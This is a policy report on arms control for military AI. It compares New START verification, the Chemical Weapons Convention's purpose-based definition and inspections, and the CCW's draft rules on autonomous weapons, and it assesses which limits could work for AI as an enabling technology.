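# What arms control can limit if military AI is an enabling technology

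## Why military AI cannot be limited the way warheads are

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they develop, build, keep or use. The best-known modern examples are the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which limited the number of missiles and warheads and, in later versions, let inspectors from each side count them. No such treaty exists for military artificial intelligence (AI). Armed forces use AI to search drone video, predict when engines will need repair, recommend targets and steer uncrewed vehicles. Many strategists doubt that a treaty could count or ban AI because, they argue, it is not a weapon.

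### The enabler premise

The political scientist Michael Horowitz gave the standard account of AI as an enabling technology in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He sorted technologies by what people design them to do. Missiles do damage, railways carry things, and telephones connect people. Electricity fits none of these groups because it is used in all of them, and Horowitz put AI next to electricity and the internal combustion engine. AI can direct a machine without a person steering it, interpret information, or help run a battle by turning large sets of data into forecasts that people or other programs act on. Its military uses are hard to separate from its civilian ones. In one of Horowitz's examples, recognising and labelling objects in a picture is much the same task in software that tags holiday photographs and in Project Maven,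 the US military programme to automate the analysis of drone video.

Horowitz asked which countries would gain power from AI. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) applies his comparison to treaties. Both treat AI as a general-purpose technology that improves many military systems and is not itself a weapon, a claim this report calls the enabler premise. This makes AI hard to limit by treaty. Civilian companies do most of the development, so the technology will be widely available and a scheme to stop its spread will probably fail. A great many governments would have to join any agreement. The term "AI" also has no precise definition, so two states could sign the same ban and mean different things by it.

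Horowitz considered only narrow AI, meaning programs built for a single task such as playing Go. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, made the same comparison with electricity for the large language models that came later. The comparison arguably suits these models better, since one model can now serve an office, a laboratory and a headquarters.

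Even if military AI is an enabling technology, some limits on it may still be possible. Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*, and states have still managed to limit rockets, aircraft and warships. Vaynman and Volpe argue that civilian uses matter to arms control because they affect a state's ability to learn what its rival is doing. On that view, AI's role as an enabling technology counts heavily against a treaty on AI as such, while a narrower agreement would depend heavily on what one government can see of another's forces.

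### Kinds of agreement, and how states check them

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes how states can intervene at different points in a weapon's life. Non-proliferation agreements, such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, try to keep the underlying technology from spreading. A ban on possession forbids states to make or stockpile a weapon without restricting the underlying technology, as the treaties on anti-personnel land mines and cluster munitions do. A numerical limit keeps the weapon legal but caps how many each side may have. A ban on use applies only to what happens in war. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, for example, forbade the use of poison gas but let states keep their stocks. One can add conduct rules, which govern what forces may visibly do, whatever technology they use. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such rules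 in 1972 for warships and aircraft that met at sea.

Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping its word, and it need not involve inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification provisions, perhaps because, as Scharre and Lamberth suggest, governments assumed they could watch each other's battleships being built. Weapons that a state can build in secret require more verification, but whatever a state reveals to prove its compliance may also show an enemy where it is weak. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, regard this trade-off as an important obstacle to arms control in general.

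### How New START counted

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, is the clearest case of a treaty that avoided the trade-off. Each side could deploy at most 1,550 nuclear warheads, on at most 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Each could own at most 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, including empty launchers.

Much of the U.S. Department of Defense's summary of New START concerns what counts as one item. A launcher was "deployed" only when it had a missile in it. A missile counted for the warheads actually on board, whereas the 1991 START treaty had assigned a fixed number to every missile of a given type. A heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, because neither side still kept armed bombers on alert. The bomber rule was a convention, and it worked because both governments could apply it and get the same answer.

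Even for objects as large as missile launchers, there were disputes over what the treaty covered. New START defined a mobile launcher as a launching mechanism together with the self-propelled device that carries it. A railway car is not self-propelled, since a locomotive pulls it, so some critics concluded that Russia could put missiles on trains outside the limits. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) cites in response a broader definition elsewhere in the treaty and a standing commission where the two sides could settle such questions.

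Checking began with a shared database that listed the location of each missile and heavy bomber under a unique identifier. The two governments exchanged the complete database every six months and told each other when items moved. Each had to give the other at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left its factory.

Inspectors then checked the paperwork in up to eighteen short-notice visits a year. Ten of the visits could go to bases with deployed weapons. The hosts told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile at the base, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles, the casings in which warheads fall back through the atmosphere, as long as the inspectors could still count them. This let the inspectors verify the number of warheads without learning anything about their design. Because the hosts could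 not know which missile would be chosen, an extra warhead on any of them risked being discovered. The other eight visits went to places such as storage sites, repair shops and test ranges, and satellites were used for monitoring between visits.

Both countries met the ceilings by the February 2018 deadline, and in 2021 they extended the treaty for five years. Russia suspended its participation in early 2023 over US support for Ukraine and stopped sending data, and the United States responded in kind. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Washington had not formally answered a Russian offer to keep to the central limits informally for a year (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). A few days later, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that his country would stay within those limits as long as the United States did. Negotiations on a successor had not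 begun by December 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The presidents of the United States, Russia and China had met in Shenzhen on 19 November but promised only a dialogue on nuclear risks.

None of this was caused by a failure of counting. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that after data sharing stopped, the US State Department could still report that Russia had made no large-scale move above the limits, though it might have exceeded the warhead ceiling by a small number for parts of 2024. American analysts reached these conclusions from their own intelligence, without visiting Russian bases.

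### Why the same tools fail for software

Suppose two governments tried to write New START again for software that finds and selects targets.

They would start with a ceiling. A limit of 700 missiles and bombers means something because the next missile takes a factory, a good deal of money and many months. The next copy of a trained model takes a file transfer. A state allowed one copy could have ten thousand by the evening, and the number in the treaty would describe nothing. (Each copy does need a processor to run on. Processors are physical objects, which is one reason why some proposals aim at chips.)

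It is also unclear what the ceiling would count. One model may run on a whole fleet of drones, and a single drone may run several models, such as one that steadies the camera, one that keeps the aircraft on course and one that picks out vehicles. If the treaty counts drones instead, it needs a way to tell which ones have the forbidden software. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a "smart" weapon may look much like a "dumb" one of the same type. An outsider may be able to see a vehicle's sensors but not the algorithm that uses them, so satellites, which were central to verifying New START, would help very little.

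Data exchanges would not work any better. A missile keeps the same serial number until it is scrapped, but engineers may revise an AI model every week, so a database updated every six months would mostly list versions no longer in use. A cryptographic fingerprint can identify an exact file, but any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and the fingerprint does not help find copies that the owner never declared.

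Warheads and military software differ most in how they can be inspected. New START inspectors needed only the number of warheads, which they could count while covers hid the design. An inspector of targeting software has to find out how the software behaves, which is very nearly the thing its owner most needs to hide, because an enemy who knows what a system recognises as a tank also knows how to disguise one. Even if the owner disclosed everything, the findings would hold only until the next update. Lamberth and Scharre point out that changing software after an inspection is far quicker than building another missile or enrichment plant. They discuss remedies, including devices that would monitor software continuously, but these need technology that was not ready when they wrote.

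Breaking a limit on warheads also tends to give rivals more warning than breaking a limit on military AI would. The ceiling of 800 launchers was meant to slow "breakout", a sudden rush past the limits by a state that had kept spare launchers in reserve. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, but that adding warheads across the submarine force would take many months, because each boat has to return to port. A rival would have time to notice and respond. A force that already owns suitable drones could enable a forbidden mode in the time it takes to install an update. Commanders are reluctant to rely in battle on something their troops have never practised, and rivals can watch exercises, but this is a much weaker constraint than having to bring submarines back to port.

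### When arms control has worked

Many successful arms control agreements never relied on counting weapons, so the inability to count military AI does not by itself show that it cannot be limited. Lamberth and Scharre studied limits from medieval crossbow bans to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions to see why some held and others collapsed. They group the reasons under desirability (how much states want a limit) and feasibility (whether a limit they want can work in practice).

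Scharre and Lamberth judge desirability by weighing a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness." Military value usually outweighs horribleness. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, yet nearly all states have given up gas, while nuclear-armed states keep their weapons because nothing else gives them the same power. Gas still has some military value. Scharre and Lamberth note that the threat of it alone forces enemy soldiers into masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Most governments have judged that this advantage is not worth the suffering and the likely retaliation.

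A weapon can be horrible because of the kind of injury it causes, its failure to spare civilians, or the danger it poses to stability or the political order. Lasers that blind permanently are the standard example, though Scharre and Lamberth admit it is not obvious why being blinded should be worse than being killed. These lasers are banned under a 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons on humanitarian grounds. The ban has held so far. It helped that armies gave up little, since they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

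A state's wish for restraint also depends on reciprocity, the expectation that the enemy will respond in kind. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 interstate wars from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter much less. Governments have broken binding treaties and kept tacit understandings, such as the Cold War restraint on neutron bombs.

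For an arms control limit to be feasible, it must first be clear what the limit bans. Before the First World War, states had outlawed gas only when it came from projectiles, so the wording technically allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. A simple rule of "no gas" would have covered both.

States must also be able to comply with a limit, not just intend to, because an accidental violation can end it. Britain and Germany both began the Second World War hoping to spare cities, and for a time they did. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz, ending the restraint.

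The next condition is that each side can tell whether the other is complying, as governments could with battleships in 1922. The last is that few countries need to agree. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, needed only two signatures, while a treaty on a weapon that dozens of armies can buy needs dozens. Earlier treaties also help. The land mine treaty of 1997 probably made the one on cluster munitions easier to reach.

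New technology makes arms control harder because diplomats have to guess how it will develop. In 1907 they prohibited the bombing of "undefended" cities, assuming that a city could defend itself against aircraft, but bombers turned out to be very hard to stop. The laser protocol prohibits weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and doesn't mention a laser's power, so the rule does not go out of date when lasers improve.

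These criteria explain old cases better than they predict new ones. Nobody can measure how horrible a weapon seemed separately from how governments responded to it, so we may be inferring the cause from the result. Scharre and Lamberth find that simple, complete bans last longest, but New START and its predecessors were exceptions, with intricate rules that worked for years. They attribute this to the treaties having only two parties and applying in peacetime. That is plausible, but exceptions to any theory can be explained this way after the fact.

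### Limits narrower than AI

Scharre and Lamberth call a ban on all military AI unworkable, and such a ban does badly on nearly every one of the criteria. Many armed forces expect AI to change warfare and will not readily give it up. Its users are too numerous and varied for a small group of states to settle the matter among themselves. Verifying the ban would involve all the difficulties of verifying software. The ban would also be unclear. Scharre and Lamberth compare a pledge of "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, which would have left open whether an army could move troops on a civilian railway or buy boots from a factory. Much military use of AI is similarly mundane, such as predicting which parts will wear out, but it still makes armies better at fighting.

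Lamberth and Scharre infer from industrial-age arms control that states could agree to limit particular military uses of AI, so long as the line is clear and each side can check the other's compliance. Industrial-age states never tried to ban the combustion engine or chemistry, but they did write rules for submarines, aircraft, poison gas and exploding bullets, and some of those rules held. The failures were not caused by unclear definitions, since everyone knew what a submarine was. The law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship, which left it vulnerable to even a lightly armed one. Lamberth and Scharre argue that the rule might have survived if the contest between submarines and merchant ships had gone differently.

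The submarine precedent is weakest on detection. A submarine was an application of the engine, but it was also a separate object that a spy could see in a dockyard. An application of AI may have no distinct physical form. A drone that attacks by itself and one that waits for an order can be the same machine with different settings, so a government may be able to define clearly what is forbidden and still be unable to find it.

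Governments that accept that military AI is an enabling technology can still try four kinds of limit. They can restrict an application, such as weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. They can reserve a military function for people, most obviously the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They can regulate conduct, such as how close an uncrewed ship may come to another vessel, without regulating the software. Or they can control the inputs to AI development, above all advanced chips and the trained models themselves. Any such limit must specify what it restricts and who can check compliance, as New START did in exact terms. New START lapsed anyway, so each kind of limit must also be judged by what happened when states tried it.

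## The Chemical Weapons Convention: controlling materials with civilian uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that governments can control a technology their civilian economies depend on. It came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. Chemical companies make plastics, medicines and pesticides with much of the same equipment and some of the same ingredients that an army would need to make poison gas. A ban on dangerous chemicals would have closed much of the industry, so the drafters defined a chemical weapon by its intended use.

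### A definition by purpose

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article II of the convention treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for one, as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion.

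The convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. It permits the use of these chemicals for peaceful work such as industry, farming and medicine, for protection against chemical weapons, for law enforcement, and for military purposes that do not depend on toxicity. An army may therefore use hydrazine, which is poisonous, as rocket fuel. Article II also classes munitions specifically designed to release toxic chemicals as chemical weapons, including empty gas shells.

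Chlorine shows how the definition works. Waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, manufacturers need it to make PVC, and the world produces tens of millions of tonnes a year. A cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks is lawful because its purpose is peaceful and the amount matches the water that the plant treats. The same cylinder is a chemical weapon if an air force drops it on a town. A large stock at an air base with no water to treat is a harder case because inspectors cannot see intent, but they can compare the amount of chlorine with what its supposed use requires.

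The definition also applies to poisons that the drafters never thought of. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the poison in the body of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was epibatidine. This toxin comes from a South American frog, and chemists can also synthesise it. In reply, the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) states that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people falls under Article II, whether the chemical came from an animal or a laboratory.

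### Schedules, declarations and inspections

This definition is too broad to guide inspections, so the Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and a fourth category for other chemical plants. These determine what states must report and what inspectors may visit. They do not limit the ban, so a chemical on none of the lists can still be a weapon.

| Category | Examples | When a state must declare it | Inspections in 2025 |
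|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin, VX, ricin | Almost any production; a state may hold at most 1 tonne in all | 11 |
| Schedule 2: some civilian uses | Thiodiglycol | Above 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 49 |
| Schedule 3: large civilian uses | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Above 30 tonnes a year | 10 |
| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | Above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for some compounds | 130 |

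Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, and it can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. A plant that makes more than a tonne of it a year must declare how much. If it makes more than ten tonnes, inspectors may visit. They compare production records with sales and stocks to see whether any has gone missing, and they check that the plant is not making a Schedule 1 chemical. They can take samples but seldom do. The OPCW planned only six missions with sampling and analysis for 2025, a year with 200 industry inspections, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

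The OPCW had carried out 3,000 industry inspections by August 2015. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the director-general warned in March 2026 that rising costs and poor security in some countries might make the 2026 plan unworkable. Late payments from member states had already forced the organisation to use up its cash reserve in October 2025.

A plant that makes only chlorine falls into none of these categories, because chlorine is on none of the schedules and the fourth category covers only carbon compounds. Such a plant is therefore not routinely inspected, even though the ban applies to chlorine, and other governments will usually learn of a violation after someone has used the chemical. In practice, the Convention works much like a ban on use for chlorine, one of the most common industrial chemicals. This makes it a weaker precedent for AI, which, like chlorine, has far more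 civilian uses than sarin.

The Convention provides for challenge inspections when routine visits cannot settle a suspicion. Any member can demand one at any site in another member state, declared or not. The host cannot refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. The host may protect its secrets by covering equipment, logging off computers and restricting sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present.

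No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one is publicly accusing another state and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, which may be why governments prefer milder procedures. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked Sudan to clarify allegations that chemical weapons were used in its civil war. The matter remained a dialogue between governments because the OPCW cannot open a case on its own initiative.

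### Destroyed stockpiles and hidden ones

The Convention's great success is that states have destroyed the stockpiles they admitted to having. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical warfare agents, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, and they have destroyed all of it. The United States destroyed the last item, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023.

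Syria is the convention's worst failure. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, and told the OPCW that it had chemical weapons at 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026). The OPCW verified the destruction of everything Syria declared, but reported year after year that the declaration was incomplete. Its investigators also concluded in several cases that government forces had continued to use chemical weapons. The OPCW team set up in 2018 to identify those responsible for attacks could not enter Syria until February 2025.

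By then Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen. The OPCW now believes that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OPCW inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. In August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

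Evidence could disappear even under a cooperative government. In January 2026, an OPCW team went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. Syrian officials said the cylinders were no longer there. The next day, they said the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard in December.

Inspection was of some use even in Syria, because the inspectors saw early on that the figures did not add up and never accepted Syria's account. But they could not make a hostile government reveal what it had left out, and the other member states could do little more than suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021. The organisation restored those rights in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026).

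Another weakness is that the convention's definition of a chemical weapon depends on its purpose. Police may use tear gas, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare, so finding a government's stock of it does not prove a violation. The OPCW does not inspect these stocks, though its laboratories have confirmed the tear gas CS in samples that Ukrainian investigators collected near the front line.

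### Detecting violations without disclosing secrets

Governments accepted inspectors in chemical plants but have refused them elsewhere. To explain such differences, Vaynman and Volpe start from the trade-off that New START avoided, between detecting violations and disclosing secrets. They argue that two features of a technology determine how severe this trade-off is.

They call the first distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions follow the same path of development, how their owners deploy them, and how fast one can become the other. A battleship is easy to identify because it has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship needs. Inspectors need closer access when the two uses are harder to tell apart, as with a uranium enrichment plant, which can look the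 same whether it is making reactor fuel or material for a bomb.

The second feature, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Wide use makes an inspection more dangerous for the host. An inspector checking one type of armed drone may learn the weak points of every other drone with the same parts, and may also see whatever else is at the base. Nuclear weapons are less integrated, so a visit to a civilian reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

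The two features produce four situations:

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear and chemical technology) |
| **Wide use** | Agreement possible if states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections (warships, aircraft) | "Dead zone", where agreements rarely emerge (cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970) |

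Vaynman and Volpe tested this theory on 24 military technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. By their own scoring, 23 episodes strongly support it, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The most persuasive episodes are those in which the same technology moved from one situation to another.

Long-range rockets became easier to control. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Soviet space programme and missile force used the same boosters and launch facilities. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

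The opposite happened with satellites. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no verification provisions. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. Armed forces had also come to depend on satellites, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could create an unacceptable risk of disclosing information. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. Bad relations between the superpowers cannot fully explain this, because the two countries signed a treaty on missiles in June 1979, during the first round.

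The theory accounts for the chemical case reasonably well. Chemistry has widespread civilian uses, but chemical weapons belonged to specialised units with narrow missions, so inspections would expose few other military secrets. Chemical companies had more to lose and pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. The OPCW's confidentiality rules are one result. Its deputy director-general explained in *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) that states must disclose enough to demonstrate compliance, and the organisation must protect what they disclose.

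Biotechnology is harder for the theory to explain. Vaynman and Volpe give biotechnology since 1953 the same scores as chemistry, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and armed forces use it little, while the wider economy uses it a lot. Yet they put biotechnology in the dead zone, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. Something besides the two scores must explain the difference. It may be quantity, since a chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, while a microbe multiplies from a tiny sample and leaves inspectors little to measure. If so, AI resembles biology more than chemistry, because anyone with a trained model can copy it.

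Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too. A military AI system will probably look like a civilian one, with any sign of its purpose in the code, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings. But armed forces and companies will use AI in so many other systems that even limited access could expose those systems, so governments will refuse it.

That conclusion is plausible, but the 29 episodes do not test it directly. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity, partly because states gain little from limiting them. They then describe AI as an enabling technology, so they are extrapolating from weapons to a kind of technology they left out of their study. They also mostly discuss AI as a whole, while the proposals that states take seriously concern particular uses. For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest rules on behaviour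 instead of limits on capabilities, and they accept the drawback that states can then respond only after the damage is done. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has this drawback for chlorine.

### What carries over to AI

Definition by purpose carries over best. A treaty could prohibit software intended to select and attack people without human involvement, and leave the same image-recognition model lawful in a tractor or a photo library. The negotiators would not have to define AI, and the rule would not expire with the next kind of model. (Those drafting rules on autonomous weapons still have to decide whether to define them by purpose or by what they are able to do.)

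The Convention's test of types and quantities does not work for AI models. Forty tonnes of thiodiglycol is suspicious at a firm that sells only enough ink to use ten, but inspectors cannot tell what a model is for from the number of copies. They could count chips instead, but most chips run civilian software.

Inspectors can also learn less from the sites where military AI is developed than from chemical plants. A nerve agent plant needs equipment that resists corrosion and contains leaks, and an inspector can recognise that equipment. But a developer can train a targeting model in the same data centre as a shopping site's recommendation system, or adapt a civilian model on a few machines in an office.

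AI also has no good equivalent of the chemical sample. Sarin in a sample from a pesticide plant is strong evidence of a violation, and the laboratory can report it without revealing anything else about the plant. Testing a targeting model would reveal far more. Evidence of cheating may also not last, because an army can delete a program in seconds, whereas Syria's hidden bombs were still there more than a decade later.

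Above all, the Convention banned an entire class of weapon. A shell full of sarin is illegal in any member's arsenal, so an inspector who finds one does not have to establish what the army meant to do with it. Armed forces will keep using AI for maintenance, navigation and intelligence whatever treaties they sign, so finding AI on a military drone would not by itself prove a violation.

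## Autonomous weapons: the rules drafted in Geneva

Governments have worked longer on limits for weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves than on limits for any other military use of AI. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. After more than twelve years of talks, they have no treaty on autonomous weapons, but they have several pages of draft rules. These rules are the most developed attempt so far to limit one application of AI without restricting the others.

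The main worry is who makes the legal judgements in an attack. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction), to hold back when the expected civilian harm would be excessive (proportionality), and to take precautions against hitting the wrong thing. A gunner can make these judgements while looking at the target, but someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to make them beforehand. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in upholding this law, points out in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

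The CCW's members agreed in 2013 to discuss these weapons and held informal meetings from 2014. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met regularly since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, the first of which is that humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons. By the 2021 review conference many governments wanted a ban, but the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among those opposed, as Kahn reported in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (2021). In 2023 the members told the expert group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning the contents of an agreement that might or might not become a treaty.

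### Two tiers of rules

Most of the drafting has followed a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. A ban on every autonomous weapon would have covered missile defences that navies have relied on for decades, and few governments with a modern navy would have signed it. Regulation alone would not have settled whether some weapons are unacceptable no matter how carefully a commander uses them.

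The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit, and those that target people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the second ban, which would cover any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile (the pattern of sensor readings it treats as a target) represents a person. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel land mines defines a mine in almost the same words.

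The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using a weapon of this kind would not risk breaking the law. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and the weapon would have to detect this. The ICRC also warns that police forces might use such weapons if anyone developed them, and that states or armed groups might modify or misuse them.

All other autonomous weapons would stay lawful under the ICRC's proposal, but armies could use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. This would rule out civilian objects that the enemy is using for military purposes, which humanitarian law otherwise lets armies attack. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries troops for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians. Unlike a tank, the bus may no longer be a military object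 if the weapon arrives an hour later.

A ban on targeting people would be the clearest rule proposed in Geneva, because a commander could apply it without weighing the circumstances of each attack. It also resembles the simple, complete bans that Scharre and Lamberth found last longest. But it has made little progress. The British campaign group Article 36 considers such a ban critical, yet conceded in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that the draft was unlikely to include one in the near term.

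### The text of December 2025

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026. He worked from a single draft, the "rolling text", which he revised as the talks went on. The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), the version dated 18 December, has five parts and opens with a reminder that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

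The first part of the draft rules defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Diplomats prefer to call this a characterization. A system must be able to do all three, so the definition excludes software that identifies targets and ranks them for an officer but does not engage them. It therefore leaves out much of the AI that armies now use in targeting.

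Under two further clauses, a weapon can still fall within the definition even if a person set the parameters of the target, for instance by telling the weapon to look for tanks, or if it is used only to damage equipment or injure people without killing them. Another clause lets states exclude certain types of system later.

The text never uses the words "artificial intelligence"; its closest reference is a passing mention of real-time machine learning. It covers a gun that follows fixed rules written in the 1980s if the gun can carry out the three tasks, but not even the most advanced neural network on a supply lorry. By regulating a function, the drafters have avoided one of the main obstacles to a treaty on AI, the lack of an agreed definition. The premise that military AI is an enabling technology is therefore no objection to the rules.

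The second part restates the general rules that humanitarian law applies to every weapon, whatever technology it uses, and binds states and people, not machines.

The third part holds the rules themselves, beginning with the prohibitions:

- States may not use autonomous weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law.
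- They may not use autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack they cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires.
- They may not direct autonomous weapons at civilians or civilian objects.
- They "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures.

Most of what the draft rules would prohibit is already illegal. An army may not attack civilians with any weapon, so repeating the rule for autonomous weapons changes nothing. The clause on manufacture and stockpiling would restrict what states possess, but it covers only weapons that could never comply with the law. A government is unlikely to put its own weapons in that class, so the prohibited tier might turn out to be empty.

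The prohibition most relevant to autonomy is the one on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit. It depends on the circumstances of use, so the same weapon could be lawful over open sea and unlawful above a town. That is sensible law, but it means a treaty could not list the banned weapons in an annex, the way the Chemical Weapons Convention lists sarin and VX.

The regulations state that autonomous weapons need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to comply with international law, and set out how states should provide it. A responsible chain of command should operate the weapon, and a human should assess the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics. The weapon should not be able to significantly change its own mission without human intervention. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it. It should stay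 within a defined perimeter and attack only "military objects".

The measure closest to a numerical limit concerns the scale of an operation. States should limit the types of target, duration, geographical area and number of engagements for a weapon operating autonomously. The longer a weapon searches, the more likely civilians are to have entered the area since its commander last checked. A larger area contains more things that the sensors could mistake for a target. If a faulty recognition program mistakes buses for targets, a cap on engagements limits how many the weapon destroys. Restricting the weapon to a narrow type of target, such as missiles in flight, makes misidentification less likely.

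But the text sets no numerical limits like New START's, so each state decides for itself how long a weapon may operate. A munition that searches one trench line for twenty minutes and another that patrols a province for two days could both satisfy the clause, as long as those responsible could "adequately" anticipate and control the effects. The measures are also worded less strictly than the prohibitions, because they use "should" where a binding rule would normally use "shall".

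The fourth part covers a weapon's whole life. Before deployment, states should carry out a legal review, test the weapon in realistic simulations and train its operators. They should try to reduce bias in the data and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They should also review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Reviewing modifications partly addresses the problem of software that changes every week, but each state does its own reviews, and exchanging practices with other states is voluntary.

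Under the fifth part, people and states remain accountable for what their weapons do, and states must have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have been illegal. The text provides for no inspections, declarations or outside body, so it leaves open how one state could check another's compliance.

Even so, many governments thought the draft was ready for formal negotiation. Brazil had said so to the expert group in September 2025, speaking for itself, 38 other CCW members and three observer states. These 42 states included France, Germany and Pakistan.

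The countries named in Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) did not include the United States, Russia, China or Britain. India and Israel, which had opposed a ban in 2021, were missing too.

### Capability, not purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon by its intended purpose. The expert group's draft definition instead depends on what a system can do, as in den Bosch put on record on the last day of the group's final session in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he explained that the words "is capable of" in the definition, by then paragraph 25 of the draft report, govern everything that follows them. Neither a system's intended purpose nor its primary function matters, he said. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function and had not adopted them.

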